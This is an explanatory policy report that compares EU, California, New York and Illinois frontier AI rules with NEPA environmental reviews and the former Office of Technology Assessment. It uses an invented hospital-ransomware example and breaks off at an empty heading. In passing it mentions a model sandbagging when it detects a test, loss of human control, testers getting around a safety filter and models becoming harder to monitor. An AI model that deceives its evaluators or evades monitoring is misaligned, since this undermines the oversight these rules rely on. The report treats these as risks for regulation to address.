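# Frontier AI laws as partial prospective assessments

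## What a prospective assessment is: environmental impact statements and the Office of Technology Assessment

A prospective assessment is a documented study of a decision's likely effects, made before the decision for the people who will make it. Recent laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to assess or report certain risks, in part before they release a model. A 2023 US executive order also imposed reporting duties until it was repealed in 2025. To judge how far these requirements amount to prospective assessments, we can compare them with two well-documented US examples, environmental impact statements and the work of the Office of Technology Assessment.

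The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project before deciding whether to approve it. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an office of the US Congress, studied whole technologies rather than individual projects. Between 1972 and 1995 it produced these studies on request for legislators, and Congress could use or ignore them.

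### A highway under NEPA

President Nixon signed NEPA on 1 January 1970. Its most important provision in practice requires federal agencies to prepare a "detailed statement" on the environmental effects of their major actions, later called an environmental impact statement (EIS). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, agencies at first had no regulations telling them how to comply, and no authority existed to enforce the law.

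In an ordinary case, a state transportation department wants federal money to build a twelve-mile bypass around a town.

NEPA binds the federal agency whose money or permission the state needs, not the state itself, and only if the agency's part in the project is a "major Federal action". The *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (as amended to July 2025) defines this as an action that the agency judges to be under "substantial Federal control and responsibility". The definition excludes a non-federal project with little or no federal funding, or one whose outcome no federal agency can control. If the state paid for the whole bypass and needed no federal permit, nobody would have to do a NEPA study. The same is true of most of what private companies do on their own account, which would include releasing an AI model. If the project uses federal highway money, the Act applies. The highway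 statute, reproduced on the free law site OpenJurist, makes the Department of Transportation the lead agency and allows a state or local body to serve as joint lead.

The lead agency then decides how much study the project needs. Some kinds of work need almost none, because the agency has already determined that they normally have no significant effect. Under NEPA these are called categorical exclusions, and in highway practice they include bicycle lanes and landscaping. Most federally funded road work qualifies for a categorical exclusion, but a new twelve-mile road will not.

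If the agency expects no significant effect, or does not know whether there will be one, it writes an environmental assessment, a short public document that gives the grounds for one of two conclusions. The agency may issue a finding of no significant impact, which ends the NEPA process, or it may conclude that the effects could be significant and that a full EIS must follow. Agencies have also long reached a finding of no significant impact by committing to measures, such as a longer bridge over a wetland or noise barriers near a school, that reduce the expected effects to less than significant.

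Suppose the bypass would cut through a wetland and take thirty houses, so the agency prepares a full statement. It publishes a notice of intent, in which it must ask the public for comments on alternatives, impacts and relevant studies. It must also consult every federal agency with legal jurisdiction over the effects or special expertise in them. For a wetland, that would mean the Army Corps of Engineers, which issues permits for filling wetlands.

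The statute lists what the statement must contain. Applied to the bypass, the list runs as follows:

- the reasonably foreseeable environmental effects of building it, such as noise, runoff and lost habitat;
- the harmful effects that nobody could avoid if the road went ahead;
- a reasonable range of feasible alternatives, among them the option of not building at all (the no-action alternative);
- how short-term use of the land bears on its long-term productivity, which for a road across farmland is a real question;
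- any irreversible commitment of federal resources.

The agency must rely on sound data and ensure the "professional integrity" of the analysis. It must commission new research only if the research is essential to a reasoned choice among the alternatives and its cost and duration are not unreasonable. An impact statement is therefore mostly a compilation of what people already know or can find out quickly, and the agency may leave a hard scientific question open if answering it would take years.

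The agency next publishes a draft statement, on which residents, local businesses, environmental groups and other agencies can comment. In the final statement, the agency answers the comments by changing the analysis or explaining why it has not. It then issues a record of decision, in which it announces its choice, names the alternatives it considered and lists the measures it will take to reduce the harm. For highways, Congress has since 2012 encouraged agencies to publish the final statement and the record of decision together. The agency may still pick the most damaging route, because NEPA governs only how it decides.

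The government may write much of the assessment or statement itself, but the 2023 amendments to NEPA require a lead agency to have procedures that let a project sponsor prepare either document under the agency's supervision. The agency must then evaluate the document independently and "take responsibility for the contents". So a document can be a prospective assessment in NEPA's sense even if the interested party wrote it.

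### NEPA as it stands in December 2026

Congress and the president have changed the law on this procedure several times since the start of 2023, each time to make reviews shorter or faster.

The complaint behind the changes was delay. The AP, in *House Passes Bill Speeding Permitting Review for Energy and Infrastructure* (2025), cited a recent study that found reviews often running to nearly 600 pages and taking nearly five years. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 set limits on both:

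| Document | Page limit | Deadline | Deadline if the sponsor pays a fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental assessment | 75 | 1 year | 180 days |
| Environmental impact statement | 150, or 300 for a project of extraordinary complexity | 2 years | 1 year |

The page limits exclude citations and appendices, so an agency can move much of its material into appendices. The deadlines are firmer. An agency may extend one, in consultation with the applicant, but only by as much time as it needs to finish. A sponsor who thinks the agency has missed a deadline can petition a court, which may order the agency to finish within 90 days, or longer if the law requires it. Congress added the paid fast track in July 2025. The fee is 125 percent of the expected cost of preparing the document, or of supervising its preparation if the sponsor writes it.

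The regulations implementing NEPA have also been removed. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a small advisory body in the Executive Office of the President, issued them in 1978 under an order from President Carter. NEPA's text mentions neither a draft statement nor a record of decision, and agencies everywhere used them because of these regulations. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies administrative procedure, summarizes the regulations in *National Environmental Policy Act* as covering draft, supplemental and final statements, their format and the comment process. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Carter's order. CEQ concluded that without it "it may lack authority to issue binding rules on agencies", and in February it published an interim rule to remove all of its NEPA regulations.

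The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) made the removal final on 8 January 2026. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) reports that CEQ received about 108,385 public submissions, some 90,000 of them form letters, and made no changes in response. The same notice lists the procedures that individual agencies have written to fill the gap, including a joint revision by the federal highway, railroad and transit administrations dated July 2025. The steps between notice and decision for the bypass therefore now depend on the highway agencies' own rules and the highway statute, and another kind of project under another department may go through different steps.

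On 3 December 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026), calls its NEPA provisions the most substantial amendments since 1969. The Act's practical effect is uncertain because agencies have yet to apply it and most of the early summaries were written by law firms that advise project sponsors. The summaries agree on the main points.

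Fewer projects will need a review because Congress narrowed the definition of a major federal action to exclude many loans, grants and maintenance works, according to Foley & Lardner's *Congress Passes BAAJA* (2026). Sheppard's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026) reports that agencies will compare only the no-action alternative and those alternatives that meet both the project's purpose and the sponsor's goals. For the bypass, this might rule out a better bus service if the state has defined its goal as a new road. Sheppard adds that the one-year and two-year deadlines remain, with different starting points, and that agencies taking part in the review generally have 90 days after the environmental document appears to decide on the outstanding permits. Agencies could previously rely on a programmatic document, which covers a whole plan or group of related actions, to support later project reviews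 for five years without fresh analysis. Foley & Lardner puts the new period at ten years. Both firms also describe new limits on lawsuits.

The Act's effect on public comment is less certain. Contractor reported in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026 Hopes to Modernize Federal Permitting* (2026) that the bill introduced in September set comment periods of 45 to 60 days, but the Senate later amended the bill. Heidi McIntosh, an attorney at the environmental law group Earthjustice, told KUNC for *New federal permitting law will have environmental consequences in Colorado* (2026) that the Act "curtails the scope of NEPA analysis", and the station lists shorter comment periods for permit applications among the Act's major provisions. Supporters see these provisions as the purpose of the Act. Labor unions, the clean energy industry and fossil fuel groups all backed the bill,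 as CBS News reported in *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*, while many environmental groups and Native American tribes opposed it.

A comparison with AI laws depends on whether "NEPA" means the law of 1978 to 2023 or the law of today. Measuring a developer's report against the older regulations holds a private company to a standard that federal agencies no longer have to meet. Even after the changes, an agency that proposes a project with significant effects must describe the foreseeable ones, compare them with the effects of doing nothing, and publish the result under its own name before it acts.

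### The Office of Technology Assessment

The OTA came about because members of Congress in the 1960s were voting on large scientific programs that they felt unable to judge. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) quotes Senator Edward Bartlett, who complained in 1963 that committees too often got their expert advice from the scientists who had conceived a program and would spend the money. Representative Chuck Mosher said in the 1972 House debate that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the experts of the executive agencies. Both men wanted advice from people who had no stake in the answer and worked only for Congress.

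Congress created the office in October 1972 to supply "competent, unbiased information" on the physical, biological, economic, social and political effects of technologies, as one factor in legislation. This range of effects is much wider than NEPA's. The founding statute, the Technology Assessment Act, required the office to identify a technology's probable impacts, establish cause and effect where possible, find other methods or programs that would reach the same goal, compare their impacts, and point out where the data were too thin to support a conclusion. The act barred the office from running its own laboratories or test facilities, and the office worked from other people's research and what experts told it.

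Studies usually began with a request from a congressional committee. Any committee chair could make one, either independently or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the members. The office's governing body, the Technology Assessment Board, could also start a study, as could the director after consulting the board. The board had twelve voting members, six senators and six representatives, with the two parties equally represented in each chamber. The director was a nonvoting member. Because neither party could outvote the other, starting a study and releasing the finished report both required some support from each party. A council of outside experts and the heads of two other congressional agencies advised the board.

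For each large study, OTA staff gathered an advisory panel from universities, industry, public interest groups and other interested parties. Panel members commented on the plan and on drafts. Unlike members of more familiar expert committees, they did not have to reach a consensus or endorse the outcome, so a report could describe a dispute among them without resolving it. The office alone took responsibility for the text.

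A typical report explained the technology, reviewed the evidence on its effects and on who would bear them, and set out policy options for Congress with the arguments for and against each, without recommending one. Some studies left out the options too, including *The Effects of Nuclear War*, which the office published in 1979 at the request of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. It examined four cases, from an attack on a single city to an attack on a wide range of military and economic targets, and described the consequences of each for the United States and the Soviet Union. It found that the effects nobody could calculate were at least as important as those the staff had tried to calculate. The study gave readers a rough understanding of what was at stake and of the limits of the calculations, without a verdict on any weapon or treaty.

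The office's founders intended it to inform members of Congress, who could then fund a program, regulate it or do nothing. It belonged to the legislature and had no power to license, forbid or delay a technology. Russell Peterson, the second director, tried to give it more independence. According to the encyclopedia article *Office of Technology Assessment*, he wanted the office to take the lead in defining federal technology policy and had it publish its own list of priority areas, including space technology and the effects of technology on employment. This was closer to the original idea of an early warning, but it displeased members who wanted the office to serve their committees.

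Over its lifetime, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. In *The OTA Legacy*, the office wrote that the General Accounting Office mainly evaluated existing programs and the Congressional Research Service gave quick answers, while the OTA did deeper and more technical work. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics complained that OTA studies could take too long for the pace of legislation. They also complained of bias, cost, insufficient public input and uneven treatment of ethical and social questions. A federal agency may not approve a highway bypass until it has finished its NEPA review, but Congress was free to vote before the OTA had reported, in which case the study came too late to inform the vote.

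In 1995 a new Republican majority seeking savings argued that other bodies could do the OTA's work and ended its funding. The office closed on 29 September 1995. Congress never repealed the statute, so the OTA still exists on paper. A 2019 House bill would have given it $6 million, but the final act included no money for it. Part of its work has passed to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019 and then set up a dedicated science and technology team. Congress can therefore still commission an OTA-style study of AI, but it has no body that mainly does such studies.

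### Frontier models, capability evaluations and system cards

Three terms from AI development recur in the laws and in the documents that developers publish under them. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at the leading edge of capability, trained on very large amounts of text and other data so that one model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and hold a conversation. The US state laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training, and the European Union has its own category with a lower threshold. A capability evaluation is a test of what such a model can do. The developer or an outside tester gives the model a series of tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a piece of software, allows it repeated attempts and often some tools, and scores the results against a fixed threshold or the performance of human experts. A system card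 is the public report in which a developer describes a model's tests, its risks and the safeguards around it, usually published on the day of release. In the bypass example, a capability evaluation is closer to the wetland survey than to the impact statement, because it supplies evidence about the model itself. The developer may or may not go on to examine who would use the model, what they would do with it, whether the safeguards would hold and what would happen if the developer waited.

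### Six questions for an AI law

NEPA assumes a public agency that decides, and the OTA assumed a legislature that might. When a company releases a frontier model, the company decides, and it usually writes the assessment as well. Neither model therefore fits an AI law exactly, but between them they suggest what to look for:

1. Which effects must the developer study? NEPA reaches the reasonably foreseeable effects on the environment, whose outer limits the courts have had to settle, and the OTA took in economic, social and political effects too.
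2. What does the developer compare the release with? It might study only the release that it plans, or it might also study a delay, a restricted release or no release at all.
3. How good is the documentation? Part of this is whether an outsider could follow the reasoning from the test results to the conclusion, and see where evidence is missing.
4. Who judges whether the assessment is good enough? It could be the developer itself, an independent evaluator, a regulator, a court or the public.
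5. What force does the assessment have on the decision? A law can require a study and leave the developer free to release whatever the study finds, or it can make release depend on the result.
6. Who receives the findings, and when? A report that reaches a regulator before release can still affect that release. One that reaches a legislature a year later can at best inform the next law.

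## The European Union: risk assessment and the Model Report

The European Union's AI Act places its duty to assess the risks of the most capable models in Article 55, which has applied since 2 August 2025. The article covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the legal category for those models. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, part of a public copy of the Act that the nonprofit maintains, a developer of such a model must do four things:

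- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model behave harmfully) and a record of those tests;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, and their sources, that may come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
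- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Only the second duty resembles a prospective assessment, and the Act covers it in a single clause. Article 55 sets no deadline for finishing the assessment, does not list its contents and does not mention a report. The duty is also narrower than a study of all a model's effects, because it covers only systemic risks, which are roughly large-scale harms that only the most advanced capabilities make possible. The Code of Practice, a separate text, sets out the steps and the documents.

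### Which models the duty covers

The Act presumes that a model belongs to the category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. According to its published answers, the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Developers who release their models under an open-source licence are not exempt from Article 55. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

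The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the day the model meets the threshold or the day it becomes known that it will. Since a company usually plans its computing budget in advance, the Commission can receive the notice while the model is still in training.

The developer may attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end when the developer learns of the decision. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of the models in the category, while protecting trade secrets.

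### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the Code and published it on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the third concerns Article 55. That chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, sets out ten commitments and divides most of them into numbered measures. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

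The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way for developers to demonstrate compliance, and Article 55 allows developers to rely on it until a harmonised European standard is published. There may be other ways to comply. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the text, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs write that the chapter specifies "a way" of complying with one subset of the duties. According to the Code's opening objectives, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

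The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. A signature does not mean that a company has a model with systemic risk, and the Commission notes that the Safety and Security chapter concerns only a small number of developers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a page of answers for developers, the Commission states that most of the relevant developers have signed the Code and are implementing it. OpenAI published an account of how its practices align with the Code at the end of July 2026. In *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, Daws (2026) linked this publication to the approach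 of enforcement.

A developer that has not signed the Code must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", in the words of Article 55, by explaining to the Commission why its own methods are adequate. The Commission then assesses the explanation. The Act does not prescribe what the explanation must contain, so a non-signatory need not produce a Model Report or use any of the tests and scales described below. In practice, the Code probably sets the expectations for non-signatories too. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, reads the requests as a sign that the office expects companies to have signed the Code or to be complying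 with its chapters another way. It is still unclear how far a developer could depart from the Code before the Commission objected.

Signatories had a year to get used to the procedure. Until August 2026, the AI Office treated those that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Since then, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties, including with fines. Developers of models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

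### The framework

A signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk across its models, and a Model Report, which applies that method to one model.

Suppose a company is training a model that it expects to be very good at finding flaws in software. It notifies the Commission that the training run will pass 10^25 operations. It must then approve its framework within four weeks, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of approval, so it should see the company's method at least about a week before release.

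In the framework, under Measure 1.1, the company must give:

- the points during development at which it will run lighter tests, set for example by time, training compute or stage of development;
- the criteria by which it will judge whether a risk is acceptable, with reasons;
- the safeguards it would need at each level of risk;
- an estimate of when it expects to have a model that goes beyond the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far, with the assumptions behind the estimate;
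- whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on the decision to go ahead, and by what process;
- who inside the company is responsible for what.

The forecast of future models is unusual in a regulatory document. The company may express it as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and estimates produced with other developers.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and assuring the board that the arrangement works. The Code presumes that a company has met the measure on allocating these responsibilities if, among other things, the executive responsible for support and monitoring does not also run research or product development. This gives some protection against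 a company assessing its own product too leniently, although everyone involved may still work for the same employer.

The company reviews the framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is inadequate or that staff have not followed it. In the review, it must list each departure from the framework since the previous review, with the reasons.

### Identifying risks and writing scenarios

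The framework describes a process that the company must complete at least once before it releases a model. Under Measure 2.1, the company starts by listing risks. Four are compulsory for every model: help with mass-casualty weapons, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The company then looks for others under broad headings such as public health and fundamental rights. It must take into account what it knows about similar models, past incidents and near misses, and anything relevant that the AI Office has communicated.

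For each risk it identifies, the company writes one or more scenarios (Measure 2.2). Samwald and colleagues define a scenario only as a situation in which the risk "might materialise", and they ask for an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail. For cyberattacks, the company in the example might describe a criminal group with ordinary hacking skills. The group uses the model to find an unknown flaw in software that many hospitals run, writes ransomware that exploits it and locks the patient records of a whole region.

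The company has to design its tests with its chosen scenarios in mind, so a company that imagined only expert attackers would learn little about how much the model helps amateurs. No outsider has to approve the scenarios before testing begins.

### Testing, modelling and estimating

The analysis begins with information that does not depend on the model (Measure 3.1). In the hospital case, this would include how many hospitals use the software, how long they take to install security updates, how earlier ransomware attacks spread, and what rival models can already do. The Code suggests literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts and expert panels, as well as surveys and community consultations about the effects on vulnerable groups. These consultations are the closest the process comes to public participation, but the Code gives them only as examples, so a company can leave them out.

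The next step is to test the model (Measure 3.2), using tests that are at least state-of-the-art. The tests must cover known dangers and include open-ended testing to find unexpected abilities and behaviour. The Code also requires them to be internally valid, reproducible, and close enough to real conditions to predict what the model will do outside the laboratory.

A developer can easily underestimate a model by testing it with poor instructions or too few tools. The Code therefore requires elicitation, which is technical work to bring out the full range of what a model can do. Testers must at least match the skills of the attackers in the scenario and the tools that real users are likely to connect to the model. They must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately underperforming when it detects a test.

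Under the Code, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and test methods, a small fraction of the time that NEPA allows for an impact statement. Testing teams need enough staff and computing power, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so that they do not mistake a refusal for an inability.

To return to the example, the company builds 50 simulated hospital networks and lets the model attack each of them once, with its safeguards removed and with the hacking tools that a criminal group could buy. It takes over 22 of the 50 networks, or 44 percent. (All the figures in the example are invented.)

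The company then has to model the risk (Measure 3.3). It traces the steps by which a criminal's first request could leave a hospital unable to treat its patients, and considers how likely the attack is to fail at each step. Even if the model scores high on tests, the attack may fail because the attackers lack money, hospitals have backups, or the police intervene. The company then estimates the probability and severity of the harm (Measure 3.4). Under the Code, it can express these as figures, such as a percentage range combined with a range of damage in euros, or as labels, such as "moderate" or "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high".

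Labels such as "unlikely" are easier to defend than numbers when the evidence is thin, as it often is for attacks that have never happened. But they are harder to check, and one company's "unlikely" may be another's "possible". The OTA's study of nuclear war could state gaps in the evidence and leave them open. A signatory must also explain its uncertainties, but it must still produce an estimate that can support a decision.

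### Outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires qualified independent external evaluators, as well as the company's own teams, to test the model for each systemic risk before release. The Code makes two exceptions. The first covers a model similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. The second covers a company that searched early for a suitable evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not find one. A company that relies on the second exception must count the missing outside evidence as extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

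Evaluators qualify if they know the risk in question, have experience in testing models, have adequate information security and agree to protect commercial secrets. They are independent if they have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and reach their conclusions free of its control. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their inputs or the model's outputs without their permission.

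The developer chooses the evaluators, and the Code does not say what share of an evaluator's income can come from the developer before the evaluator counts as dependent. The AI Office has held a workshop on how to define qualifications and independence and published a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. No public body has to vouch for the results, whereas a federal agency must vouch for an impact statement written by a sponsor.

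Measure 3.5 requires companies to monitor their models after release, including through outside testing. A company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. According to a German trade press report, *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office told signatories at a meeting on 17 July 2026 that analysis of how people use a model can form part of this monitoring and inform the risk assessment.

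### Tiers, the safety margin and the second round

Under Measure 4.1, the company uses its risk estimates to decide whether each risk is acceptable. For each risk, it defines tiers of danger based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level, so that the company always has a higher threshold to watch for. For risks other than the four compulsory ones, it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

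The company in the example has written three tiers for cyberattacks into its framework:

1. The model speeds up the work of skilled attackers.
2. The model takes over at least half of the simulated hospital networks without expert help.
3. The model does the same against the better-protected network of an electricity grid operator.

The Code requires a safety margin that takes into account later improvements to the model, weaknesses in the tests and the chance that safeguards will fail. The company has set its margin at ten percentage points, so it treats tier 2 as starting at 40 percent instead of 50. At 44 percent, the model is therefore in tier 2. The company's estimate for the hospital scenario without safeguards is "probability: likely, impact: high", which is unacceptable under its own criteria.

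The company now needs safeguards (Commitments 5 and 6), and its framework already lists the ones for tier 2. It installs a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks, and it gives the full hacking abilities only to security firms that it has vetted. It also protects the model better against theft, because a thief who copied it could remove the filter. The company then repeats the identification, analysis and verdict. This time testers try to get around the filter on the version meant for the public, and they take over 2 of the 50 networks. The company lowers its estimate to "probability: unlikely, impact: high", which its criteria allow. Signatories have committed to go ahead only after judging the risk acceptable.

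The company chooses every number in this chain, though it must describe and justify each one. Another developer could set tier 2 at 80 percent with a margin of five points, and the same model would not reach it. The Code provides no common scale for comparing the two. In November 2026, the Future Society and other groups complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations (summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about test results and computing power.

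The argument for letting developers set the scale is that the science of testing is young and a fixed threshold could be out of date within a year. The Code calls the most effective methods "an evolving challenge", and because signatories have to keep up with the state of the art, a company that publishes a better method may raise the standard for all of them.

### The Model Report, part by part

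The company explains all this to the AI Office in its Model Report, normally by the day of release. Small companies may go into less detail.

The first part describes the model (Measure 7.1). The company outlines how the model works, how it was trained, what it can do, and how it differs from the company's earlier models. The company also lists the versions it will release and how their risks differ. It provides the specification of how it wants the model to behave, including the topics the model should refuse and the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything. The company must describe how it has used the model and expects it to be used, including any use in building or testing other models, so the report covers some internal use.

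The second part gives the company's reasons for proceeding (Measure 7.2). The company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and name the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Naming these conditions is demanding because the company can no longer treat them as surprises. The company must also describe how it reached the decision and whether advice from outside evaluators or governments informed it.

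The core of the entry for the hospital scenario might read as follows. With its safeguards removed, the model took over 22 of 50 simulated networks, or 44 percent. The limit for tier 2 is half, but the safety margin lowers it to 40 percent, so the model reached that tier. With the filter and restricted access in place, attackers succeeded on 2 of 50 networks, and the company rates the remaining probability as "unlikely" and the impact as "high". The justification would fail if a reliable way around the filter became public, if an unvetted customer obtained the full hacking abilities, or if the model's next update raised its score.

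The third and longest part documents the evidence (Measure 7.3). The company reports how it identified the risks, the results of its risk modelling and its assumptions about how people will use the model. It compares the risk when the safeguards are working with the risk when the model's abilities are fully drawn out. It gives all the test results relevant to understanding the risks, explains how it ran and scored the tests, and compares the model's scores with human scores where available. It also describes its safeguards and security measures and the limitations of each.

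The company must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that others can interpret the results independently. The hospital example has two evaluations, one with and one without safeguards, so the AI Office would receive at least ten of the hundred records. Five random records from the second evaluation would miss both successful attacks about four times in five. Two other rules partly make up for this. The company must include any records that "materially inform" the understanding of a risk, although it decides, at least at first, which records those are. It must also supply a larger random sample if the AI Office asks for one.

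The same part covers the next six months. The company describes in general terms how it intends to develop the model further, including by using other AI systems, how later versions may differ in their abilities, and which new safeguards it plans. The drafters accepted that such plans change, and the AI Office is to read them with that in mind.

The fourth part (Measure 7.4) contains or links to any available reports from the independent evaluators and outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators keep control over what they publish, and the company does not endorse their findings by including them. The company must also explain its choice of outside evaluator or, if it used none, show which exception applied.

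The fifth part covers developments that matter beyond the one model (Measure 7.5). If the company has found, for example, a cheaper training method or a new way of improving models, it must tell the AI Office enough for it to understand how this changes the risks. The same applies if the model's written reasoning has become harder to follow, since developers rely on reading it to notice trouble. This part serves a similar purpose to the OTA's work, because it informs a public body about where the technology is heading.

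### Keeping the report up to date

Under Measure 7.6, the company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined the report's justification. These grounds include one of the failure conditions coming true, a change in the model's abilities or use, a serious incident or near miss with this or a similar model, and better test methods that cast doubt on the earlier results. If the company's own change to the model triggers an update, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. For instance, the hospital company could not connect its model to new hacking tools and assess the consequences afterwards.

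For its most capable models, the company also updates the report at least every six months. It may skip this if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk. Each update includes a log of what changed and why.

In November, Uuk reported that the Commission had requested information from two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, after several incidents in 2026 made headlines worldwide. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

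### Counterparts in an impact statement

Several parts of the EU procedure resemble parts of the NEPA process. The table matches the NEPA steps from the bypass example, and the programmatic documents and supplemental statements that agencies also use, with their nearest equivalents for a signatory.

| NEPA procedure | EU procedure under the Code |
|---|---|
| Programmatic document for a group of projects | Safety and Security Framework |
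| Notice of intent, with a request for comments | Notification to the Commission, without a request for comments |
| Foreseeable effects | Scenarios, risk modelling and estimates, for systemic risks only |
| Harmful effects that nobody could avoid | Risk that remains with the safeguards working |
| Alternatives, including no action | No counterpart; the report compares the model with and without safeguards |
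| Short-term use against long-term productivity | No counterpart |
| Irreversible commitment of resources | No separate heading; whether a harm is reversible counts when the company identifies risks |
| Draft statement and public comment | No counterpart |
| Record of decision | Reasons for proceeding |
| Supplemental statement | Updated Model Report |

The Model Report has stricter evidence requirements than an impact statement. A highway agency can mostly rely on existing studies, whereas a signatory must run new tests on its model every time it carries out the full process, unless earlier results are still good enough. NEPA's list of contents for an impact statement also has no equivalent to the duty to name the conditions under which the conclusion would fail, or to the regular six-month update.

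The report is less useful for choosing among release options. The company has to show that the risk of its planned release is acceptable, and it can do so without examining what would happen if it waited half a year or released the model only to vetted users. It may consider these options when it picks its safeguards, but the Code does not require it to report the ones it rejected.

The two procedures also differ in who takes part. Residents along the bypass can object to a public draft, but outsiders have no such draft of the Model Report, and the full version goes to the AI Office under the Act's confidentiality rules. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it omits sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken the safeguards.

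## California, New York and Illinois: frameworks and transparency reports

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, all much closer to one another than to the EU's procedure. New York rewrote its law to match California's, and Illinois adopted most of the same text and added an audit. Under each law, a large frontier developer must publish a standing framework for assessing catastrophic risk (roughly, mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage from one incident) and a transparency report on each model it releases. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

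### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or enable a mass-casualty event or similar harm, and would have forbidden release if an unreasonable risk remained. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to have a yearly outside audit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it picked out models by size and cost without regard to where people would use them. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency about safety practices, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents.

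Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted much of this advice. The Assembly added the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act to the bill on 5 September 2025, according to the California Legislature's analysis *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, according to his office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Steptoe, in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, notes that the final law is narrower than the initial proposals, which included a "kill switch" and third-party audits.

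The legislature gave its reasons in the Act's opening findings, which *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, reproduces in full. According to the findings, the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail, so the state would make reporting mandatory. The findings add that safety will depend in part on developers taking "due care", but the Act does not make this a general duty. SB 53 requires developers to publish their assessment method and report the results, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to assess a model and withhold it if the risk was too high.

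### Which companies the Act covers

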